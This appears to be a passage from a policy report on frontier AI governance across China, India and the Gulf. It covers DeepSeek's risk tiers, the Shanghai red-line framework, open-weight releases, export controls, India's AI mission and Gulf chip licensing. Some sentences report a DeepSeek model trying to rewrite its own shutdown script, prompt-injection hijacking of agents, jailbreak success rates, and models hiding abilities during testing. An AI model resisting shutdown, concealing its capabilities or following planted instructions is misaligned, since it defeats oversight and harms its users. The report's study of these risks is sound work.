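Comparing a new model with existing ones is sensible, because if criminals can already download a stronger model, a weaker one gives them little that is new. But if a rival carelessly published a model that gives real help with nerve agents, DeepSeek could place a slightly weaker model in the lowest tier, where neither the red-line analysis nor the committee's approval is compulsory. One company's bad decision would lower the standard for everyone using this method, which is a good reason for developers to agree on absolute limits.

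The top tier has such a limit, but few DeepSeek models may reach it while the company trails American developers by months. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers. In future model cards (the documents that accompany a release), it will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model, but it has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check DeepSeek's judgement that a model is safe enough.

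Much will depend on DeepSeek's ethics committee. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that they may invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases, which should help. But some committee members will come from the teams that want to ship the product, and the committee doesn't have to include any outsiders.

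### The Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines

For its red lines, DeepSeek refers to categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote. They published the first version in July 2025 and have since produced version 2.0. A red line in this framework is a threshold of intolerable risk, and a yellow line is an early warning before it.

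To classify a model, evaluators consider three things in each risk area: how it will be deployed, the source of the threat, and the capabilities that would enable the harm. For a biological attack, these might be an open-weight release, a terrorist group without expert knowledge, and the model's ability to correct mistakes in laboratory work. Evaluators test for the capability and then judge whether the three together cross a line.

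The result puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and should control who has access. In the red zone, it should suspend development or deployment. A model can be green for one risk and yellow for another.

In the laboratory's first published assessment, in July 2025, no model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none had reached it for cyber offence. Later that year, researchers from the laboratory and two other Chinese institutions tested seven frontier models on PACEbench, which simulates attacks on networks with several computers and real defences. The models managed some attacks that needed only a single flaw but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past real defences such as web application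 firewalls. According to Concordia AI, the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant real-world cyber threat. By July 2026, however, Kimi K3 had completed the simulated 32-step network attack in one of its ten attempts.

The laboratory is probably the best equipped in China, technically, to judge where models fall on these lines. It trains large models itself, and its OpenCompass system covers hundreds of benchmarks. But Triolo, Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also develops models that compete with those it might judge. It can test a model without permission once a company has published the weights, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

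### Three assessments of Chinese models

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from Chinese and foreign developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then combines the two into a risk index. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July and reported in its August update that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

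These findings are compatible because a model's overall risk can rise if it refuses slightly more harmful requests but becomes much better at carrying out the rest. That ability can improve quickly, as GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is more than double its predecessor's. Some of the increase may also come from differences between the old and new versions of the platform.

In late November, Concordia AI published a test of whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. The model tried to in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. A person running downloaded weights would not have those guardrails.

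CAICT's tests focused on how people could misuse models that write code. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", but anonymised most of the detailed results. Non-experts who asked for attack code in ordinary language got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attempts to get round their safeguards. When testers supplied existing code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time.

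CAICT also tested DeepSeek's R1 with the payments company Ant Group and found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which it called a "new type of content security risk". When it measured how often 15 models made things up, every one did so more than 10% of the time, according to another issue of ChinAI. Its original benchmark from April 2024 included a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, but its update for early 2025 reported only on made-up answers.

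Companies register for CAICT's tests voluntarily and can receive a certificate afterwards. This arrangement gives them a reason to take part but makes it awkward for CAICT to name those that do badly. CAICT planned tests in June and July for its 2026 round and promised to publicise the results.

The third assessment, *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It examines systems from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, and draws on interviews and a roundtable with dozens of experts. Despite its title, it uses a different framework from Shanghai's and divides the dangers to the United States into three domains: military, cyber and biological threats; censorship, influence and espionage; and economic dependence. Remler concludes that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive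 cyber operations, and that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

The 12-fold figure matches a result from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of R1-0528, a DeepSeek model that was already old by the time of Remler's report. CAISI planted instructions in material that an agent would read while doing a task, to see whether they would divert the agent from what the user wanted. The figure therefore measures how easily an outsider could hijack the agent, not how willing DeepSeek's models are to help a criminal who asks.

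Some of the disagreement between these assessments is political. On a Chinese test of content safety, a model scores higher if it follows the Party's line on sensitive subjects. Remler counts the same behaviour as a threat, because the model could spread that line to millions of foreign users. A change that improves a model's result on one assessment could therefore worsen it on the other, and more careful testing would not settle which result is right.

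Assessments also differ because assessors compare different things. Remler argues that the size of the gap with American models is a poor guide to danger, because a Chinese system that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American one is better. This argument is strong for misuse risks, and it is a useful corrective to DeepSeek's tiers. The date of testing also matters. CAICT tested models from mid-2025, so its "medium" average is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

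On cybersecurity, however, the evidence is mostly consistent. CAICT, which is part of the Chinese government system, found in 2025 that advanced attacks on models' safeguards succeeded more than 60% of the time. A year later, Anthropic reported a range of 64% to 100% for GLM-5.3. These figures are not directly comparable because the tests used different models and methods. But CAICT has no commercial reason to make Chinese models look bad, so its results make Anthropic's more believable.

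Loss of control gets much less attention. Concordia AI tests for it directly, but CAICT gives it a lower priority, and it does not clearly fit any of Remler's three domains. According to Concordia AI, CAICT itself believes that foreign tests generally emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests emphasise compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A joint testing programme would have to start by choosing hazards that both sides want to measure. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin found unprompted support for an international standard on safety evaluation, possibly linked to the UN and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

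### Why developers cannot take weights back

A company that discovers a fault in its online service can correct the model or switch it off for every user. It has no such control over published weights, because anyone who has downloaded the files can copy them, share them and run them offline. The company can delete its own copy and publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone use the new version.

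Filters on the developer's servers do not come with the weights, so DeepSeek now tests every candidate for open release without them. The model being tested still has the refusals it learned in training. A determined user can weaken these by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on examples of it answering harmful requests. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training a model from the beginning. DeepSeek's test will therefore underestimate what a skilled attacker could get from the model. The estimate would be better if testers also tried to remove the learned refusals.

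Attackers face some practical obstacles. Running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, roughly as much as three Nvidia H100 chips have. A typical home computer can't run it, though a criminal group could rent the hardware. Some malicious tools are also limited. CAICT warned about KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool that people could download from the code-sharing site GitHub and install in under five minutes, but an analysis that Ding cites found that such tools were technically underwhelming, though they helped low-level hackers. These obstacles will shrink as models become more efficient and better at exploiting flaws.

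### The argument over openness

Chinese developers have strong business reasons to publish weights. Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that they have too few chips to serve many users while also training their next models. When a foreign company runs a downloaded model on its own hardware, the developer needs no chips to serve that company. The publicity from a release also helps start-ups attract investors and staff. Text chatbots earn little within China, so companies depend on foreign demand for growth.

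Open models also benefit the Chinese government. They help build a market for Chinese chips and bring Chinese technical standards to developing countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Xi Jinping put openness at the centre of his speech on AI in Shanghai in July 2026. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their weights, and described Alibaba's more closed approach to some of its models as a business decision.

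The public case for releasing weights is that it gives more people access to capable models and lets outsiders study them closely. A university or small company in a poorer country can run such a model without paying an American provider or sending it sensitive data, and security teams can use one to check their own code. Concordia AI could compare a DeepSeek model with and without its guardrails, for instance, whereas outside researchers can examine the strongest unreleased American models only if the developers give them access.

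Some American opponents of open weights also have money at stake. According to Lawfare, a source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes cheap open models as a threat to America's bet on leading through frontier systems. An American company can lose customers to such a model whether or not the model is dangerous.

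But commercial motives don't make the safety objections wrong. The main objection is that released weights can't be recalled, so scrutiny after publication may come too late. A developer could get much of the same scrutiny before release by giving outside testers controlled access to the weights, as Zhipu partly did with GLM-5.3. It could then still act on any serious problem they found.

Remler adds that countries relying on Chinese systems give Beijing leverage over them. The argument is more convincing for online services than for open weights, since China could cut off a service but not weights that users have already downloaded. Users would still depend on Chinese developers for newer versions, and a model could contain security flaws or political bias that its users do not notice.

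For most models, the case for releasing the weights seems stronger than the case against. The case for release is much weaker when a model's main advance over existing open models is in building cyberattacks or weapons, because attackers would gain a new ability immediately and defenders would need time to respond.

### What China's export controls cover

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that could give the state a say in these decisions. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Twenty-three of them involve AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering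 vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*.

Officials would treat selling a service differently from transferring technology. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs (interfaces that connect a model to other software), even if the models contain restricted technology. The controls would apply when a company deploys such a model abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

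The authorities still allow companies to release weights openly, although a strict version of these rules could have ended the practice, because publishing weights transfers the technology. Until the final catalogue is issued, companies must register specified exports in advance. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Concordia AI also concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

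The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and not directed at any country. That is hard to accept in full, because Reuters and the *Financial Times* had reported in July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. Chinese leaders want foreigners to adopt Chinese AI but don't want to give away technology that would help a rival.

The controls could still be useful for safety. Until now, Chinese officials have had no clear procedure for stopping a company from publishing dangerous weights, and an agreement to keep such weights away from terrorists or criminals would need one. Much would depend on how officials apply the draft's categories, since a model good at finding vulnerabilities can often write the code to exploit them. Because the proposal is mainly meant to protect valuable technology, officials could also approve a model that helps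 with attacks if it contains no commercial secrets, and block a harmless model because it contains some.

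## India's AI programme and its position on safety

No Indian developer is close enough to the frontier to have to consider, as Zhipu and DeepSeek did, whether a model is too dangerous to publish. India matters to the companies that are because it has so many users and engineers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called India the company's second-largest market in February 2025. *India's AI Gambit*, from the Indian strategic think tank NatStrat, argues that the country "can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from AI leaders" because it supplies so many of their customers and so much of their talent and data. Indian officials have mostly used that position to ask for wider access to AI, but their view of its dangers began to change in 2026.

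### The IndiaAI Mission and its chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years. Planned investment towards China's 2030 computing target is $532 billion over five years, more than 400 times as much, although that figure presumably includes private money.

The Mission mainly offers Indian developers cheap access to GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. By February 2026 its pool had more than 38,000 GPUs, and the government was aiming for 100,000, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). Start-ups and researchers pay about ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. Even if every chip matched an Nvidia H100, the pool would have less than half the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger. Fourteen companies supply the chips, as Business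 Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports, so no developer could use them all for one training run.

Indian projects may be using only a small part of this capacity. The news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, totalling 9.3 million GPU-hours. The full pool could deliver that in about ten days, though the total may leave out chips the government has set aside for the largest model builders. But in October, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian developers were struggling to get chips, memory and power, while the Mission's suppliers were preparing to sell capacity to foreign companies. One possible explanation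 is that suppliers earn more from those customers.

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) objects to the emphasis on chips. Computing subsidies take more than 40% of the budget, yet the computing cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year without India's help, while data in India's many languages will not appear without public money. This is a good argument if the aim is useful services in Indian languages, but a weaker one if the aim is to approach the frontier, because the computing power needed there keeps rising. The October shortages also suggest that Indian companies can't yet count on cheap chips.

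Foreign companies are also building in India. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. That is more than twelve times the Mission's total budget. Such projects give India some influence as a host, but the companies that own them decide who uses the chips.

### Sarvam and BharatGen

The government had selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models by August 2026. Twelve were for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight were for small language models. The best-known developers are Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay.

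Sarvam released its latest open-weight model, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November 2026. It uses only about 10.3 billion of its 105 billion parameters at a time, which makes it cheap to run. A compressed version fits on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, according to 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* ("India's Sarvam AI releases upgraded open-source model that runs on a single graphics card"). Sarvam also cut the price from $0.44 to $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments).

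In Sarvam's own tests, the average score on eight tasks for conversational agents rose from 42.6 in February to 73.9, and the score for Indian languages from 30.1 to 79.1. The scores improved rapidly, but they don't measure how far Sarvam is from the frontier. Kanchwala's *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* compares the model with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. Sarvam is therefore competing on price and language, at a level well below the Chinese and American models that CAISI compared.

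The size of Sarvam's training runs also shows what a global limit on AI development would mean for India. In July 2026 the company announced models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the larger model this gives

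6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so this model would be just under the limit and would need approval and monitoring. Sarvam's next planned model would probably exceed it. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* describes a model with more than a trillion parameters, trained from scratch in India and priced at a fifth of what global rivals charge. If it used 30 billion parameters for each token, it would reach the limit after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens. India would then have to give up its most ambitious domestic model because of dangers that American and Chinese companies are much closer to creating.

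MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build* reports that BharatGen has the largest grant in the model-building programme, ₹988 crore ($112 million), for open-source models that work in many Indian languages. Its Param2 models were approaching wider use in November 2026. By then BharatGen had an eight-member advisory board, including the head of the National Stock Exchange and two former deputy chiefs of the armed forces, according to Kanchwala's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*. The board advises on governance but cannot make decisions, so it could not stop a release.

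Both projects grew out of concern about dependence on foreign AI. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar says it is important for India to have "our own ability to build models". But Sarvam has started a cloud service that hosts foreign models, and critics accuse it of drifting from its original purpose. Kumar answers that Sarvam can both sell computing services and train its own models, which is true if revenue from the services funds the training. Indian customers who choose the foreign models will still depend on foreign developers for improvements.

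### The people who write the policy

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is primarily responsible for AI. Its minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announces the major decisions, and its senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, has voiced the government's preference for relying on existing laws. Abhishek Singh, another senior ministry official, also ran the IndiaAI Mission when the government drew up its AI guidelines in 2025.

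Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, is the government's link to scientists. He has chaired a high-level advisory group on AI since 2023. A subcommittee of that group wrote the first draft of the guidelines, which drew more than 2,500 public submissions. In July 2025 MeitY set up a second committee to revise the draft.

Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, served on the subcommittee and chaired the second committee (MeitY, 2025), so he is the academic most directly responsible for the final text. The other members included Singh and the Mission's chief operating officer, a researcher at Microsoft, a technology lawyer, and the co-founder of a software industry think tank. People who promote and finance Indian AI therefore helped decide how strictly to regulate it.

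The government also planned to take a stake in at least one developer, Sarvam. It would receive 1–2% of the company in return for subsidised computing, in a funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That stake is too small to distort policy by itself, but the ministry that would have to order Sarvam to delay a model is also responsible for the success of Sarvam's programme.

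India's AI Safety Institute is meant to supply technical expertise. Vaishnaw announced it in January 2025 as a hub that gives projects to universities and companies, a structure described in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). Its early work concerns bias, privacy, deepfakes and ways to make models forget data. It also represents India in the international network of safety institutes. But it cannot demand access to a model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews India's institutions and finds no AI regulator and no powers specific to AI.

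### The November 2025 guidelines

Ravindran's committee based the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on seven principles, or sutras, adapted from a report for the central bank. The most debatable is "Innovation over Restraint", under which, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". China's Governance Framework likewise makes innovation its "first priority". However, Chinese companies need official approval before they launch a chatbot, while the Indian committee advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary.

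The committee recommended that existing bodies, such as the central bank for finance, regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", and said regulators should prioritise "real and present harm". This approach makes sense for most applications in India, since a bank regulator understands a faulty lending model better than a new AI agency would. It does not help with a dangerous open-weight model, because the harm could come from someone whom no sectoral regulator supervises.

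Loss of control is one of the committee's six categories of risk, alongside malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. It warned that advanced systems might set up "covert protocols" with one another and cause a disruptive loss of control. It proposed human review of critical decisions, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to intervene, as in high-speed trading.

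These are sensible controls for a system that a bank or power company has installed. They assume that the operator can see what the system is doing and that the circuit breaker will work. The first assumption would be false for a model that hides its abilities during testing, as in some of the cases in China's framework. The committee's examples do not include biological weapons, but NatStrat warns that terrorists could use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's call to hold off on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

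The committee's proposal most useful to other countries is a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report incidents confidentially and without fear of penalties, and the national cyber-emergency team would help monitor weaknesses in critical sectors. India could then pass useful warnings to other governments. But the database was still a proposal in late 2026, and companies that lose nothing by staying silent may not report their most embarrassing failures.

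The committee expects India's large pool of skilled workers and the wide use of AI to raise productivity and create jobs, and it recommends more training. It asks the Safety Institute to study AI's effects on labour, but sets out no plan in case AI replaces more workers than it helps.

### Plans for an AI law

The judgement that India needed no AI law lasted less than a year. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a new government body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for companies that develop language models and chatbots. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Its main subjects would be safety, harm to users and deepfakes, which he called a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" (*AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes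 key focus*, The New Indian Express, 2026). *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) adds skills and inclusion to the list.

Two weeks later Vaishnaw went further and said that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that required legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). This reverses the guidelines' conclusion but is consistent with their reasoning, because the committee had based that conclusion on the risks at the time and listed new laws as a long-term step.

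The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The delay came amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Ministries often give respectable reasons for missing deadlines, so MeitY's explanation may not be sincere. If it is, progress in frontier AI is now affecting a law that officials had presented mainly as a response to deepfakes. The published paper will show whether they want to regulate models as well as their uses.

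### The New Delhi summit and its declaration

India had its best opportunity to shape the international agenda in February 2026, when it hosted the fourth AI summit and the first in a developing country. Earlier summits had invited fairly small groups, whereas India admitted about 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The organisers also set a Guinness World Record by getting 250,946 people to take a pledge on responsible AI in 24 hours, according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026).

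The agenda had seven themes, called chakras: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. Only one dealt directly with safety. Many sessions were about AI sovereignty, a country's ability to control the AI it relies on. Kratsios, representing the White House, used the same idea to sell American chips and models, presenting them as a way for independent countries to achieve "strategic autonomy".

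The organisers delayed the declaration by a day to collect more endorsements. "We are just trying to maximise the number," Vaishnaw told reporters, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris statement, endorsed the declaration, as did Russia, which had not signed at Bletchley Park. China, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Israel, Iran and Ukraine are also on the list, but Pakistan, South Africa and Nigeria are not.

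These governments commit to very little in the declaration. They mostly take note of new initiatives, such as a charter for spreading AI resources and a network of scientific institutions. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "risk" and "safety" do not appear. In the section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The declaration does not mention loss of control, AI assistance with weapons, pre-release testing or thresholds at which a developer should stop.

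The declaration probably won much of its support because it was weak. In New Delhi, Kratsios repeated America's rejection of global AI governance, so a stronger declaration would almost certainly have lost the American endorsement. Brookings sees that endorsement as a possible opening, because it suggests that Washington will accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. Such cooperation could be enough for shared science and common testing methods, but not for limits on development.

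### Did India push safety aside?

The case against the summit is that governments had set up the series at Bletchley Park to deal with dangers that no market or single country would handle, and it was one of the few places where American and Chinese officials discussed them together. Governments can already discuss development at the UN, the World Bank and many other forums. By February 2026, models were also far more capable than those that had alarmed governments in 2023. On this view, India gave up a rare opportunity to address these dangers in exchange for a large number of signatures.

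The summit still addressed safety. Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in New Delhi, and several organisations held sessions on testing. The summit also encouraged companies to invest in safety research and take part in multilingual evaluations. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, published by ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore, argues that India widened the agenda to cover development and inclusion, and gained standing as a bridge between rich and poor countries.

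The stronger Indian reply is that access and present harms are themselves safety questions. A model that wrongly denies someone a job or a public benefit has harmed that person, and a test designed in California may not detect the reason. *Astra* (2026) makes this argument for India, citing evidence of caste bias in large language models and proposing that safety tests there cover caste, religion and region. The guidelines emphasise another present harm, deepfakes of women. Countries without access to capable models can't test them or train testers, and would have to trust foreign companies' assurances.

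This reply justifies putting bias and language on the agenda, but not leaving catastrophic risk out of the declaration. A pandemic started with the help of AI would kill people in India too, and probably more of them than in countries with better hospitals. The two concerns also overlap in testing, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that was rare in its training data. India could make an unusual contribution by testing whether frontier models will help with cyberattacks or pathogens when asked in its 22 official languages, but the Safety Institute would need access to those models and staff with the right expertise.

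### Why India stayed out of WAICO

India did not join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) when 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026) reports. The Indian government does not seem to have given a detailed public reason. Before a 2025 regional summit in China, Indian officials had reportedly decided to welcome dialogue on AI governance but stay out of the new body to keep India's "strategic autonomy", according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons.

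India's behaviour elsewhere supports both explanations. Its Permanent Mission to the UN has said that there can be "no better framework multilaterally than the United Nations". At the UN, India can speak for developing countries without accepting China as the host. India has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains for chips and AI. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* interprets this as hedging rather than a break with China, since India has also made minerals deals outside the group. India's pool of subsidised chips depends on foreign designs, mostly from American companies, so it has good reason not to annoy Washington.

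The Week warns that this caution could leave India isolated while many of its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies help to write WAICO's rules. This would harm India if other developing countries adopted WAICO's standards, because Indian companies would have to meet them to sell AI there. For now, India's absence probably hurts WAICO more than India. WAICO's claim to speak for developing countries is less convincing without the largest of them, and any testing rules it agreed would not apply to Indian developers or to the foreign companies that serve India's users.

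## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as hosts of AI computing

The UAE joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group which also includes India, in January 2026. It has tied its AI plans to the United States much more closely than India has, and Saudi Arabia is moving the same way. Both Gulf states have plenty of money, land and energy, but their own models are far behind the frontier. They matter because they are filling large data centres with American chips, and the United States attaches conditions to those chips that resemble what a global AI agreement would need.

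### What each country has built

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and US governments announced a UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). At that size, it could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the project. The first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners.

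No part of the campus seems to have been serving customers by early December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts (MW) and that engineers were starting to test the equipment before use. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* had promised 500 MW in 2026.

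A gigawatt can power about 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), so 200 MW can power about 100,000. A GB300 does roughly 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100. Once full, the two buildings would therefore have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, three times that of Huawei's Horinger campus and about a fifth that of Colossus 2.

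Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, runs Saudi Arabia's programme. Its plans are even larger than the UAE's, but it has achieved much less.

| Humain project | Plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cloud | 35.1 MW by 2027 | 1.1 MW running in September |
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 250 MW more from 2027, 1 GW by 2030 | First systems running since August |
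| Oxagon campus, Red Sea coast | 1.5 GW | Work begun on the first 100 MW |
| Al-Saad data centre, Riyadh | 100 MW, possibly 200 | Out to tender in October |

The 1.1 MW figure comes from *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026). That is enough power for only about 470 Nvidia chips. The AMD cluster is bigger. Middle East AI News reports that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, expected to install 13,000 AMD chips in 2026. These would draw up to 18 MW before cooling. Humain aims to reach a total of 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034.

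New announcements can include capacity that was already announced. In October Humain announced up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems, or about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) breaks this down into 14 MW for a first phase, 20 MW for Humain's cloud and 50 MW for an unnamed American customer. Adding the first two to the 1.1 MW already running gives the 35.1 MW that Humain had announced in September. So the only new part was probably the American customer's share, which still depended on a final agreement.

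Humain is also preparing electricity well ahead of chips. In November a state fund agreed to lend it up to $293 million for chips that would use about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could supply 1,000 MW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

War has complicated these plans. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the rest of the campus will probably be spread across several sites, and officials are considering putting some of it underground. G42 says work is going as planned.

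### Gulf models

The best-known developers are Humain and two institutions in Abu Dhabi: the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research centre, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). TII's Falcon 180B was one of the largest open-weight models when it came out in September 2023, but TII has since concentrated on smaller ones. Humain's ALLaM has 34 billion parameters and is designed mainly for Arabic.

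MBZUAI released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in September 2025. It did well for its size but was well behind the frontier models. In the university's own tests, it scored about 71% on GPQA Diamond, compared with about 86% for GPT-5, which was released a month earlier.

MBZUAI made K2 Think by further training Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, though it later trained a larger model, K2-V2, from scratch. K2 Think shows that an Emirati institution can keep Chinese hardware out of its data centres and still build on Chinese models, a kind of dependence that chip controls do not affect.

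### How the chip licences work

American exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced chips to Humain. In November 2025 Humain and G42 each received approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, enough for about 70 MW. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor. The department had still not published the requirements in January 2026, when the Middle East Institute urged it to release them.

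Who owns the chips matters a great deal. In October 2025, the US government approved chip exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle while G42 was still waiting, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The chips would be in the same country either way, but the US government evidently trusted American owners more.

The UAE's position improved on 10 July 2026, when a new rule took effect. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the full text. An export to the UAE now works as follows:

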